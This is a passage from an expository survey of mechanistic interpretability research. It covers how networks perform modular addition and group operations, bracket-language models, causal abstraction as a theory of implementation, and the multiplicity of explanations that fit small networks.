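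The proposed remedy adds a penalty when training the alignment map. For each swap, the researchers average natural hidden states that have the variable values intended for the altered state, and they penalise the altered state's distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion weights, small penalties brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial task with ten classes, training on a form of the penalty alone cut a measure of the mismatch from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignment maps trained this way also worked better on classes left out of their training.

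Grant, Han and colleagues stress that staying closer to natural states lowers the risk but does not eliminate hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. The remedy also requires examples of natural states to average. The counting networks provide these because they naturally pass through nearly every combination of count and phase. But no such examples exist when a researcher wants to test whether a network could represent a combination it has never met, which is often the most interesting case for compositionality.

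### One score, several descriptions

Even when the swapped states are realistic, an average score can be hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm may describe the network well on most inputs, or it may describe it poorly on all of them. Pîslar and colleagues examined this problem in GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, after training it further to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to the fourth layer, they could swap each number separately, so the model had not yet begun to add. By the eleventh layer, only the total remained. Between these layers, no informative description fitted perfectly, and the best were that the model had already added the first two numbers, or that it still held the third separately.

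They therefore allowed different descriptions for different inputs. For each candidate description, they tested swaps between every pair of inputs and looked for the largest group of inputs on which it met a chosen standard of accuracy. They did the same with a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, which has only 64 possible inputs. At the tenth layer, no single description was perfectly accurate on more than about half of the inputs. One combination of two descriptions covered 75%, and another 88%.

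These figures suggest that one description is not enough, but they don't show that the model switches between complete algorithms. Several of the combinations pair different stages of the same calculation, such as "has not yet added the first number" and "has added the first two". The model may follow one procedure for all inputs but be further along with some of them at the layer being tested. Pîslar and colleagues also chose each group of inputs using the same swaps they used to measure how well the description fitted that group, so some improvement was bound to appear. A stricter test would be to specify in advance which inputs belong together, for example all sums with a small first number, and then check the prediction on swaps not used to form the groups.

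## Reconstructing the whole mechanism of a small network

Interchange interventions usually test one proposed variable at a time. For a few very small networks, researchers have tried to explain every step from input to output, most thoroughly for networks that perform modular addition. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. The total starts again from zero whenever it reaches a fixed number, the modulus, so 8 + 6 modulo 12 is 2. Researchers can test every possible input because there are so few.

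### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and went on to answer nearly all the others correctly. They concluded that it works like this:

1. Each number a becomes an angle, wa, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. The step size w is 360°/113 multiplied by a whole number called the frequency.
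2. The network combines the two angles using the identities cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos w(a+b−c), which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It adds up these cosines over several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5 with a single frequency of 1, so that each step is 72°. The number 3 is at 216°, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and 4 is at 288°, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The identities give a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588 for the sum, which puts it at 144°. The five possible answers then score as follows:

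| c | Angle of 3 + 4 − c | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 144° | −0.809 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0° | 1.000 |
| 3 | 288° | 0.309 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 |

The answer is 2. One frequency is enough in this example, but modulo 113 the two numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998 against its 1, and a tiny error could make one of them score highest. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its two neighbours score about −2.

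Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. Sums of cosines of the predicted form explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. For 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation. To check the account, they also removed parts of the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies made performance much worse, while removing everything else cut the error measure by 70%.

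During training, the network soon memorised its training pairs but did badly on new ones for thousands of rounds, then improved quite suddenly, a pattern known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the outputs depended on the five frequencies and found that the circular mechanism had been growing gradually since about round 1,400, although performance on new pairs did not jump until after round 9,400. A researcher who tested only the network's behaviour at round 9,000 would have concluded that it had just memorised a table. Barez and colleagues report that a later theory, which treats grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, predicted new effects that experiments confirmed.

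### An exact rule without symbolic steps

No step in this mechanism resembles counting up from 3 or carrying a digit. The rule is exact, because the cosines reach their maximum only at the right answer. The network applies the rule with small errors, but these don't affect its output as long as the right answer still scores highest. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of the turtle and the Ferrari suggested that reliable inference requires items that mean exactly the same thing each time. In this network, slightly imprecise continuous quantities produce reliable answers, so perfect performance on a rule-governed task is not evidence for the classical claim.

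Each number enters the network as a discrete item with its own vector, which is something like a symbol. But the symbols do not survive as constituents of the result. The sums 3 + 4, 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 all give 144° modulo 5, and that angle doesn't show which numbers were added, just as a bee's home vector doesn't record the legs of its journey. The mechanism also doesn't require whole numbers. If an experimenter set the first angle halfway between those for 3 and 4 and added 4, the formula would give a tie between 2 and 3. A lookup table has no entry for 3.5, so this would be a good test of whether a trained network works with angles.

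### A second algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock and found that some very similar networks use a different one. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and they attributed this multiplication to the transformer's attention mechanism. They trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value. The network with fixed attention also placed numbers on circles, but then averaged the points for the two numbers being added. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Pizza, because the averages lie inside the circle and the network has to determine which slice each one falls in.

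Three pairs that add up to 2 modulo 5 show how it works:

| Pair | Direction of the average from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 + 1 | 72° | 1.00 |
| 3 + 4 | 252° | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 72° | 0.31 |

All three averages lie on one line through the centre, since 72° and 252° are opposite directions. The averages of pairs with a different sum lie on a different line. The network therefore needs to identify the line and ignore which side of the centre the point is on. It can do this with absolute values, without multiplying anything. Averaging two vectors is also closer than the Clock is to what the fly's navigation circuit does.

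The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. Its score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so the network should favour the correct answer by a smaller margin when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On a real clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs average to the centre even though their sums differ.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they restricted it to one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. The network normally avoids such errors by using several circles with different weak spots. For each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Someone who had tried only the Clock might well have accepted 75% as a decent fit and wrongly predicted that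 the network would produce the same output scores for every pair with the same sum.

Many networks fitted neither description. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if its number vectors followed cosine waves almost perfectly. By that standard, 34% of their one-layer transformers were circular, as were between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the vectors lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms these networks used.

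### The search for a single description

Later work has tried to show that these differences are superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks to a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. You can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The numbers that share a given remainder form an evenly spaced set, called a coset, and only one number in the range belongs to both cosets.

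A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to divide by, so McCracken and colleagues propose "approximate cosets", which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. A unit responds when the answer falls within its set, and units with different frequencies together narrow the answer down to one number. They predict that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow only slowly with the modulus. According to their formula, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough modulo 113 for a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by a tenth of the maximum score, and eight are enough modulo 1,130. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew roughly as predicted.

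They also found that networks trained modulo 66, a composite number, favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. This is better evidence than the general fit, because a theory about circles alone would not predict it. Still, the shared description is very abstract. It covers both the Clock and the Pizza because it doesn't specify how a network combines two numbers, which is the only difference between them.

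In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They examined the inputs to the middle-layer units of the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. For units with the same frequency, these inputs formed a filled disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than the circle that the Clock predicts. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the inputs to which units responded most strongly were also distributed very similarly whether attention was ordinary or fixed.

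Their appendix gives reasons to doubt that the two types of network are the same. Zhong and colleagues had measured whether small changes to each number's vector affect an output in the same way, as they should in a Pizza but not in a Clock. On this measure, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found what they describe as a very strong difference between ordinary and fixed attention. They also found that some units in networks with ordinary attention respond to the sum itself, as Nanda and colleagues had proposed. The evidence suggests that most of these networks rely mainly on Pizza-like units and that ordinary attention adds some multiplication.

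Barez and colleagues' description of the algorithm as trigonometric identities therefore fits the network's outputs better than its intermediate steps. One could test those steps by taking two sums with the same answer, such as 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 modulo 5, and swapping their internal states after the network has combined the two numbers. In a Clock, these states are identical, so the swap changes nothing. In a Pizza, the swap leaves the answer the same but lowers the network's confidence in it for 3 + 4 and raises it for 0 + 2.

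### How noisy units produce a right answer

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how individually unreliable units can together add correctly. The paper studies a simpler type of network, with 512 units and no attention, trained to add modulo 23. Each unit settles on one frequency and a starting angle, or phase, φ. The unit responds to cos(a+φ) + cos(b+φ), where a and b now stand for the numbers' angles, and contributes to answer c with strength cos(c+2φ).

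For their theory, He and colleagues let each unit square its input, which makes the votes easy to work out. A unit's vote for c is then

(cos(a+φ) + cos(b+φ))² × cos(c+2φ).

Within each frequency, the phases are spread evenly around the circle. Averaging over them cancels every term that still depends on φ and leaves

½ cos(a+b−c) + ¼ cos(2a−c) + ¼ cos(2b−c).

The first term favours the right answer, while the other two favour 2a and 2b. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer, 2, scores 0.75 when the terms are summed over both possible frequencies. The doubles, 6 and 8, reduce to 1 and 3 modulo 5 and score 0.125 each. The other two answers, 0 and 4, score −0.5 each. He and colleagues therefore describe the network as approximating a "flawed" indicator of the correct sum.

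The unwanted terms disappear if each unit has unrelated phases for the two numbers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that such a network, with ordinary threshold-like units, adds correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of units grows. The network's weights are chosen by formula, so the proof shows that the design works but not that training produces it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find unrelated phases in networks that receive the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together.

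These results make it hard to say how many algorithms there are. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing it. The method is to make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its performance on the task. If the two networks share an algorithm, each one's internal states should be at least as similar to those of the other's variants as to those of its own.

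Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers with known programs for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted its items. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of different sorting programs had an average similarity of 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The measure can therefore detect partial similarity, which seems to be what comparing the Clock and Pizza networks requires.

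### A network that looks up variables before it adds

A network can add without combining reusable parts. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, made the task harder by letting letters stand for numbers. Given c = 1, b = 17 and b + 19, a two-layer transformer had to answer 36, working modulo 59. The letters' values changed between examples, so the network couldn't memorise them.

Exoo and colleagues traced how one trained network solves the task. In the first layer, each number picks up information about the letter it belongs to, while the position that will produce the answer picks up the two terms of the sum. In the second layer, that position attends to the numbers whose letters match. The network then adds the vectors for the two numbers and passes the result to the same set of units, whether the numbers came from letters or appeared directly in the sum. When Exoo and colleagues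 ran this final adding circuit by itself on all pairs of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time.

This is closer to compositional symbols than anything in the pure addition networks. The link between b and 17 is temporary, and the network uses the number the same way however it found it. The network also passed two tests on new combinations. It scored 99.4% on pairs of numbers that Exoo and colleagues withheld from training in every form, including those with letters. It scored 99.6% when letters appeared in positions where they had never appeared in training, for example as the first term of a sum instead of the second.

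The high score for terms in new places is less impressive than it looks, because the network doesn't need to represent "first term" and "second term" as roles. Since 14 + b equals b + 14, it can add the two vectors together without keeping their order. Subtraction would be a better test because 14 − b and b − 14 differ, so a network trained only with b in second place would have to represent b in a new role when it came first.

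### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of items with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another example is the set of all 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The order matters, unlike in addition. Researchers who trained networks on this group disagreed about what the networks had learned.

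In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks solve any such task by a generalisation of the Clock. A matrix can represent a rearrangement as well as a rotation. On their account, the network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes each possible answer c. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The network detects this using the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, which is largest for the identity matrix. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos w(a+b−c), which is Nanda and colleagues' formula.

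Stander, Yu and colleagues examined the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) and reached a different conclusion. They found circuits that sort rearrangements into cosets. One coset, for instance, contains the 24 rearrangements that put object 1 in position 4. If b moves object 1 to position 3, and a moves whatever is in position 3 to position 4, then doing b and then a puts object 1 in position 4. A circuit can compute this without working out where the other four objects go. Several such facts together identify the answer.

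The disagreement bears on whether the network has symbols. "Object 1 in position 4" is a filler in a role, so a reader who accepts the coset account could credit the network with something like a list of roles and fillers. The matrix account gives no such reason. (Even on the coset account, the reading has limits, because some cosets of this group do not correspond to a simple fact about one object.)

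A network's outputs cannot always show which mechanism it uses. Suppose a network checks all five objects and gives each candidate answer one point for every object it puts in the right position. The correct answer gets 5 points, and no other can get more than 3. The matrix account represents each rearrangement as a five-by-five grid, with a 1 wherever an object moves to a position and 0 elsewhere. The trace of such a grid counts the objects that stay where they are, so the matrix account gives each candidate the same score as the object-by-object check does. Under either account, we would therefore expect the network's scores to match the matrix formula closely.

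Evidence from inside the network separates them. If its units respond identically to all the rearrangements in a coset, they discard distinctions that a full matrix multiplication would have to preserve. McCracken and colleagues say that the coset findings refute the claim that all these networks use the matrix method, and they want to extend their own theory of approximate cosets to every group. They acknowledge that they have not tested the many groups between modular addition and rearrangements.

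### Guarantees as a test of an explanation

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and two co-authors addressed the dispute later in 2024, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They kept the matrices but had them act on a limited set of vectors that the group's operations only rearrange. Each of these vectors corresponds to a coset, so the matrices and cosets are two descriptions of the same structure.

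They also proposed a stricter test, using an explanation to prove that the network is accurate. Running a network on every input always establishes its accuracy, and for this group that means 14,400 pairs. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less work, by dealing with many inputs at once.

Suppose an explanation accounts for most of a network's weights and shows that these give the right answer a lead of at least 3 points over every other answer. If the unexplained weights can change any score by at most 1 point, they can reduce that lead by at most 2, so the network is always right. If they can change a score by 2 points, the lead could disappear, and the explanation no longer proves that the network is right. An explanation that leaves out something important will therefore tend to fail as a proof, even if it fits the network well on average.

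Wu and Jaburi's team used their combined account to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for a substantial share of their networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. Neither the matrix nor the coset explanation alone gave them a useful guarantee. This is good evidence that both earlier accounts were incomplete, but it doesn't show that either was false, since a proof can also fail to give a useful guarantee because its bounds are too loose. A guarantee of accuracy also doesn't show that the explanation is the only correct one.

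### Bracket languages and the missing stack

Bracket languages test something closer to grammar. Their strings contain several kinds of bracket, and each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so ( [ ] ) is allowed and ( [ ) ] is not. Sentences nest similarly when one clause interrupts another. The textbook solution is a stack, a list that gains each opening bracket at its end and loses it when the matching bracket arrives.

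A transformer can solve a bracket-matching task without focusing its attention at each point on the last bracket that is still open, the pattern that would be expected if it used a stack in the most obvious way. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Li and colleagues proved that one layer's attention can look almost random in a network that still solves the task. In their experiments, ordinary training also produced networks with very different attention patterns, even when they severely restricted the design.

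A made-up network shows how completely uniform attention can be enough to keep a record of nesting. Each opening bracket contributes a vector for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket contributes the same vector with the opposite sign. After ( [ ] {, the square brackets cancel, and the total is "round bracket at depth 1" plus "curly bracket at depth 2". This is a tensor product representation of the stack's exact contents, with depths as roles. A researcher who saw only the flat attention pattern would conclude that the network keeps no record of nesting, and would wrongly predict that it can't tell which bracket has to close next.

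Researchers can also mistakenly credit a network with a stack. Attention that picks out the last open bracket looks like one, but the network may do most of its computation elsewhere. Attention patterns show where information could come from. To find out what a network represents, researchers also have to examine what each item contributes and how later layers use it.

### Simplified descriptions on new inputs

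Another 2023 study, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested descriptions that seemed to have passed the relevant checks. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on bracket languages and code completion. They then simplified the vectors that control attention, either by keeping only the directions in which the vectors varied most or by replacing similar vectors with a single one. Researchers often use these methods to see what a network is doing.

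The simplified networks behaved much like the originals on strings like those in training, but matched them less well on strings with new structures, such as deeper nesting. In some cases, the original network handled the new strings and the simplified version failed, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the original. In others, the simplified version generalised better, which would have led them to overestimate the original.

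This could happen in a network that records depth with two numbers. The first rises by one with each level until level 5 and then stops, while the second stays at zero until level 5 and then starts to rise. If the training strings never go deeper than five levels, the second number never varies, and any method that keeps only the main variation will discard it. The simplified network will agree with the original on every familiar string. At level 8, the original still records the depth, but the simplified version represents level 8 the same way as level 5.

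This problem doesn't arise for modular addition, where researchers can compare a description with the network on every possible pair. They can't do this for bracket strings, which, like sentences, are unlimited in number. Claiming that a network has a general rule for nesting means predicting how it will handle strings nobody has tried, and a close fit on familiar strings does little to support that prediction. A better check is to write down how the description implies the network will handle strings nested more deeply than any in training, including the errors it should make, and then run the original network on them.

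## How many symbolic descriptions fit the same network

More than one description of a network may correctly predict the result of every test. If one of them includes roles and fillers and another does not, the tests have not settled whether the network has compositional symbols. Philosophers met this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to compute.

### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

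*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) begins with an early proposal by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Under this proposal, an object implements a computation if we can match the object's physical states with the computation's states so that changes in the object correspond to steps in the computation.

Putnam later argued that this condition is far too easy to meet, because any open physical system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, realises any finite automaton. For example, a rock lying in the sun can be matched to an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states at four successive minutes, r1, r2, r3 and r4, are all different. If r1 and r3 count as A, and r2 and r4 count as B, the rock goes from A to B, back to A and then to B again, as the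 automaton does. Different labels would match the same rock to a different automaton.

David Chalmers replied that implementation also depends on what a system would do if its state were different. The labels on the rock cover only what happened, so they don't specify what would have followed if the rock had been in some other state at the second minute. Chalmers also required the system's state to have separate parts that correspond to parts of the computation's state. A network that implements a program with a count and a phase, for instance, must have a separate part for each, and changing only the part for the count must have the effects the program specifies.

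Interchange interventions test this directly, but researchers who use them may not have answered Putnam, because they also choose how to divide the hidden state into parts. That choice can reintroduce the freedom Putnam had in labelling the rock.

### Causal abstraction as a theory of implementation

Geiger and colleagues turn Chalmers's idea into a definition based on causal abstraction. A network implements an algorithm if we can convert the network's description into the algorithm in two steps, and if interventions on the algorithm's variables have matching effects in the network. The first step, translation, redescribes the network's state with new variables without losing information, for example by rotating a hidden state. The second step groups the new variables into larger ones and ignores any left over.

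Their simplest example needs only the second step. In a hand-built network for the hierarchical equality task, one hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Both units output zero when the first two items match, and one is positive otherwise. Together, the two units are the variable S1, which records whether the first pair matches.

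A second example shows that a translation can compute a variable the circuit doesn't store separately. This circuit solves the same task with two internal variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches, and D2 holds the final answer, which the circuit works out in one step from all four items. The output copies D2 and ignores D1, so the circuit doesn't seem to use the obvious algorithm, which compares each pair separately and then compares the results. A translation can still recover that algorithm's variables, S1 and S2, because D1 and D2 together determine whether the second pair matches. If the first pair matches and the answer is no, for example, the second pair must be different. The translation can define S1 as D1, and S2 as "same" whenever D1 and D2 are both positive or both negative.

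With these definitions, the circuit passes every interchange test for the obvious algorithm. For example, the base input could be A A B C and the source D E F F. D1 is "same" for the base and "different" for the source, and D2 is "no" for both. After translation, the base has S1 "same" and S2 "different". Replacing its S1 with the source's makes both variables "different", and translating back gives D2 the value "yes". The circuit then answers yes, as the algorithm predicts, but the translation, rather than the circuit, computed that answer and wrote it into D2.

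A rotation could not have done this. If we write "same" and "yes" as 1 and "different" and "no" as −1, S2 is D1 multiplied by D2, and rotations don't multiply coordinates together. The case for the two-step algorithm therefore depends entirely on which translations we allow.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a suitable translation exists far more generally. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

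1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sentences and digital images qualify.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
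5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It recodes the hidden states that actual inputs produce so that no two states have the same number at any position in the code. Any single number in the code then identifies the whole state, and therefore the value of any variable in the algorithm.

The proof then deals with the combinations that arise only when an experimenter swaps numbers between inputs. The algorithm specifies an answer for each combination, and the map sends the combination to a hidden state that no input produces and from which the network happens to give that answer. Each combination can have its own hidden state because the combinations are countable, while the hidden states that lead to a given answer are uncountable.

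The map in effect stores the answer the algorithm would give after every possible swap. The hidden states only have to be distinct from one another, so it doesn't matter how the network computed them.

The theorem is narrower than Putnam's argument because it applies only to networks that already solve the task. It does not imply that a network that reverses lists implements a chess program, so it does not undermine claims about which task a network performs. But Chalmers's reply to Putnam does not apply to the theorem, since the swaps do test what would happen if one part of the state were different. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe it as an even stronger argument than Putnam's that implementation is trivial. If the map is unrestricted, successful swaps do not support the causal claim that the network implements one algorithm rather than another.

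### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity, first on small three-layer networks for the equality task. How easily S1 and S2 could be recovered from each layer depended on the kind of map. With rotations, they were much harder to recover from the third layer than from the first two, which might seem to show where the network holds these variables. With reversible neural networks as maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

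They then repeated the analysis on networks with random weights. The most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on a task with only two possible answers. A researcher who saw that score for a trained network could easily take it as good evidence that the network had learned the two-step algorithm.

The result for language models was more extreme. The task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested openly available language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. At every size, the map reached 100% on a model with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so they don't even meet the theorem's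 fifth condition. The map must therefore have supplied much of the ability that the swaps seemed to reveal.

Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfect from before training began until the end. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Rotations improved roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The eight-layer map's score alone would have hidden this change. Reporting the simplest map that works, alongside the result for an untrained control, is therefore much more informative than reporting the highest score.

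Sutter and colleagues also trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, where its accuracy was low. A variable for the pattern ABAB or ABBA should not depend on the names, so the map had probably learned something about the particular names in its training sentences.

Allowing only rotations would exclude the worst cases, but also some real variables, such as the list items that the smallest GRUs stored by magnitude. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a strict map can miss structure that a network uses, while a flexible one can make the network appear to have structure that it lacks. The looser map that made two different programs fit the counting networks may be a milder case of the second problem.

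Even flexible maps have limits in practice. Sutter and colleagues tried a third algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first item and works out everything else at the end. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible networks, because the hidden states seem to identify the first item. Failing to find an algorithm in a network is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm doesn't fit.

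### Implementation and good explanation

Geiger and colleagues discuss answering the theorem by allowing only simple maps, or by requiring that each variable represent something independently of its causal role. But they are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is complicated, because an experimenter can use even a contrived map to control the network. They instead restrict what counts as a good explanation.

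Their account still includes representation. They say an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. The last criterion conflicts with the search for an algorithm that fits the network perfectly. Suppose a network for the equality task wrongly treats one pair of different items as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and under that description the network makes no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. Anyone who thinks that networks have approximate symbols faces the same choice whenever an edit fails, because the failure could be an error or part of a more complicated rule.

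Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation mainly by whether it predicts behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes show the same relation as two faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too. Geiger and colleagues report a similar finding by Huang and others, that locating causally meaningful variables in a language model helps predict how it will handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

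This reply explains what was wrong with the map that failed on new names, but it is less helpful for the circuit that works out its answer in one step. If the arrows enter that circuit as the same kinds of input as the faces, it will also give the right answer, so success with arrows doesn't show that the two-step algorithm is the better description. Geiger and colleagues mention that predictions about how a system will behave after further learning might separate the two descriptions. A network that already holds S2 as a variable should quickly learn to report whether the second pair matches, while the one-step circuit would first have to learn how to work this out from D1 and D2.

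The reply also makes it much less interesting to claim only that a network implements an algorithm. If a list-reversing network implements every algorithm for reversing lists, then saying that it implements one with roles and fillers tells us nothing specific about that network. The interesting claim is that the network implements this algorithm under a simple map that also works on cases not used to fit the map. McCoy and colleagues come close to this standard by testing a linear map on withheld pairs of letters and positions.

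### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Rival explanations can also arise from sources other than flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks and found very large numbers of rival explanations that met commonly used criteria.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A circuit is a part of the network that still connects the inputs to the output, and they tested each possible circuit by deleting everything outside it. They found that 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activity. They found 45,543 interpretations, an average of about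 536 per circuit.

One unit can support two interpretations if its activity takes more than two values. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The unit computes OR if we count anything above 0.25 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 0.75. John Kolen's objection to extracted automata was based on the same kind of freedom in interpretation. Later gates in the circuit can rule out some of these interpretations, but in the XOR network hundreds remained.

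Méloux and colleagues also worked in reverse, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate variables. They tested every candidate with interchange interventions and found 159 assignments that passed all the tests, including some for each algorithm.

As the width of the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful assignments grew from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

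These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different units, so a circuit with one dispensable unit can add hundreds to the total. Explanations that look different may also turn out to be equivalent, as the matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication largely did. But the two XOR algorithms have different intermediate steps, so perfect scores for both don't settle which one the network uses.

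XOR is also unusually easy to fit, with only four input combinations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, and adding more gates made no significant difference. A network that reverses thousands of lists has to satisfy many more constraints, so it may have fewer rival explanations for its size, but the network is much too large for anyone to list them all.

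Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept any explanation that lets people predict and control a network's behaviour. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that involve different underlying entities but give the same predictions. This approach works well for someone who wants to edit a network's output, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the network has symbols, because the answer depends on which explanation is true.

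### Thirty networks with perfect accuracy

Networks trained on the same task can also differ from one another. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 GRUs, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of units that carries this information in each network. They copied the chosen units' values from a run on one three-symbol string into a run on another, then gave the network three more symbols. The swap succeeded if the network's answer was right for the string the values came from, followed by the new symbols.

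Each group of three symbols has eight possibilities, which makes 512 combinations. He and colleagues calculated the success rate over all of them for every set of units. They counted a set as sufficient if more than 90% of its swaps succeeded. The smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

The networks may still all be running the same algorithm, the two-state machine with EVEN and ODD, with the state spread over more units in some networks than in others. The result shows that accuracy doesn't reveal how compactly a network stores a variable, but it doesn't show that the networks compute in different ways. The size of the smallest set also depends on the cut-off. During one network's training, the smallest set shrank from four units to three when the best three-unit set passed the 90% cut-off, although the network was equally accurate just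 before and after.

### How many interventions a claim needs

He and colleagues also proved how much evidence such claims require. The amount depends on how well an experiment can distinguish the actual network from the most similar one for which the claim would be false. If the permitted experiments can't distinguish them at all, no number of trials is enough. For example, they designed a recurrent network and a simple chain of units that respond identically to every input at a given delay. Recording only the output at that delay will never distinguish the two, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

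When the experiments can distinguish the networks, the proof gives a minimum average number of trials. Take the claim that a certain set of units succeeds more than 90% of the time, and suppose that its true success rate is p. If we accept a 5% risk of making the claim when it is false, the minimum is

ln 20 ÷ [p ln(p/0.9) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.1)].

| True success rate | Distance from the 90% line | Minimum average number of interventions |
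|---:|---:|---:|
| 94% | 4 points | about 290 |
| 92% | 2 points | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 1 point | about 5,230 |

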